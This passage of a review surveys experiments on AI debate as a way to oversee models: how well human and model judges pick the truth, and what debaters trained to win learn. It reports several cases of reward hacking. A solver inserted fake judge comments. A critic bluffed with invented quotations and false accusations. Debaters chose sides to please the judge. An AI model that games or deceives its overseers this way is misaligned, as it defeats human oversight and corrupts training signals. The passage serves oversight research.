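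Letting the two sides reply to each other made almost no difference. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also saw the replies 94–99% of the time. If replies hardly matter, a single criticism may be enough for labelling answers, although the 2018 claim is about debaters who have to defend a lie against further questions.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

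Carro, Mester and colleagues published the most direct test of the 2018 worry, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, and chose them so that a mistaken general belief would lead people to the false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research. In fact, the policy restricted an existing market.

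About half the human judges started with the wrong general belief. Each judge picked a statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither knew what the judge believed.

Debate corrected more beliefs than it spoiled, raising judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single consultant didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the honest side's margin in debate was small, and the percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 judges, a sample too small to rule out a true win rate of 50%. When the researchers added judges who read the same kind of debate and then discussed it in a group, the honest side won 61.3% of the time, which is clearly better than chance.

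Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. A developer who kept only these verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of the data and still reward the liar one time in four.

The researchers also tried several judges per debate, one of the remedies Irving and colleagues had suggested. Majority verdicts in small groups were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, and 65.3% when the votes of more confident judges counted for more. Human groups were no more accurate after discussing their verdicts (62.2%) than before (63.0%).

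Language models did worse than people at learning from the debates, though they knew far more at the start.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (not significant) |
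| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The honest side won 79% of the debates that Claude Sonnet 4 judged, but this is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because the model would probably have been right more often without reading the debates. The small Gemma model lost all the benefit of its own knowledge when it read them.

The Gemma result fits the threshold idea, but the full table doesn't show a simple threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than Gemma, lost accuracy, while people who started below 50% gained. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, as Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results also suggested. If the gap is very small, the debaters have little to tell the judge, and if it is very large, a model judge can't assess what they say. This explanation requires that people can assess arguments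 that small models can't.

The researchers also instructed each judge to believe either the true or the false general claim. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 stick more closely to whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. With a consultant, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. One explanation is that a judge who hears a good case on each side returns to what it believed before, which is how belief bias would work in a debate.

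Other models resisted the bias better. When its assigned belief was false, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, though it was still wrong about four times out of five. Telling a model to argue from a certain perspective is a poor substitute for an actual belief, because the model may only be playing a role. The researchers acknowledge this, and that no expert checked their statements.

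An earlier experiment found higher accuracy among judges with strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with different beliefs about it. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and models imitating people with the same backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. The models may have done better because they had learned the facts in training and the instruction to imitate people didn't fully suppress them.

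### Debaters trained to win over the judge

Most of these debaters never trained against the judge they had to convince. The 2018 proposal requires such training, which gives debaters thousands of chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, is the most informative test so far of debate with such training.

One model, of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solved mathematics problems, and Bob criticised each solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Bob therefore got a higher reward for objecting whether or not Alice was right, which made him the honest debater when her answer was wrong and the dishonest one when it was right.

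In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he was soon winning on almost every question. The model had started out solving just under two-thirds of the problems, so Bob must have been beating many correct solutions. The judge was mistaking length for quality. The researchers then limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, and he stopped dominating. They think that, with current models and rules, debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. A word limit also prevents an honest Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

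With the limit in place, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than when Alice trained without an opponent. Alone, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by the later part of training she did so in almost every answer. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob as her opponent, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

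This suggests that the honest side's advantage can hold steady as both debaters improve, a weaker result than the growing advantage in the debates about hidden texts. The advantage held only under the word limit.

The researchers also weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff. He invented quotations, wrote in capital letters and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a turn to reply raised her accuracy nearly to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply, although she too used capitals and accusations.

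Replies made a difference here but not in the May experiment, probably because Bob's reward now encouraged false objections. In May, Bob was free to agree, which left the other side little to refute. Replies also made no difference with the stronger judge, which already did well enough without them.

Another test separated recognising a wrong answer from convincing the judge that it was wrong. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to decide whether her answer was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

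They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. She ended up solving problems about as well as before, presumably because it was easier to win with a correct solution. This also happened without Bob, so it isn't evidence that refutation made the difference.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* summarises two other experiments with less encouraging results. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that did best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning added little.

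All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. In the main experiment, the judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models, so a person judging a much stronger system might have different weaknesses.

### Whether models argue better for what they believe

If lying is harder, a model should be less persuasive when it defends something it thinks is false. In the experiments so far, lying means defending the wrong answer, but a model assigned the right answer may not believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore asked four models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which the models gave stable answers. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

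Models won more often when they defended their own opinion. This favours the 2018 claim, though the reason may be that Haiku, the judge, shares many of the debaters' opinions and so already agreed with them. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, it preferred the ones that went against the model's opinion, especially for clarity and relevance. Models may put more work into arguing for a position they don't believe.

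The study found two other effects that could let a liar win. When a model could choose its side and knew what kind of person the judge was supposed to be, it tended to choose the side that person would favour rather than the side it believed. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

Small models can persuade a judge of their own strength to accept a lie. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one copy of a model gave the right answer to a question about a common misconception, and another copy argued hard for a false one. A third copy, acting as judge, often chose the false answer with high confidence. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each side spoke only once, so the honest side had no chance to refute the lie.

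In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, false beliefs also spread among judges. Groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate after reading it. A judge in the minority gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time if it had been told the truth, but adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time if it had been told the falsehood. Carro and colleagues think this might count against the 2018 claim. The evidence is weak because the judges were defending assigned beliefs under pressure from a majority. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

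Questioning can expose a false case even without an opposing debater. Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers to hard science questions. A second model challenged it and rejected most of the defences. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how well they would do.

### Judging one small step

Most of these judges had to weigh whole arguments, but under the 2018 theorem and the later rules, the judge only has to settle one small question at the end. That should be easier, but it isn't always. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

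Errors in small checks accumulate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and the organiser misjudges 5% of those she checks. If she checks ten at random and rejects the schedule when any of them seems to fail, she will reject a perfect schedule 40% of the time. If the schedule has one conflict, she will reject it only about 68% of the time.

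In a debate, she needs to make only one check. Bob names the requirement he says fails, she looks at it, and she is right 95% of the time whether he is honest or not. But a dishonest Bob would choose the requirement she is most likely to misread, such as one involving two sessions in rooms with nearly identical names, and her error rate on that one could be far above 5%.
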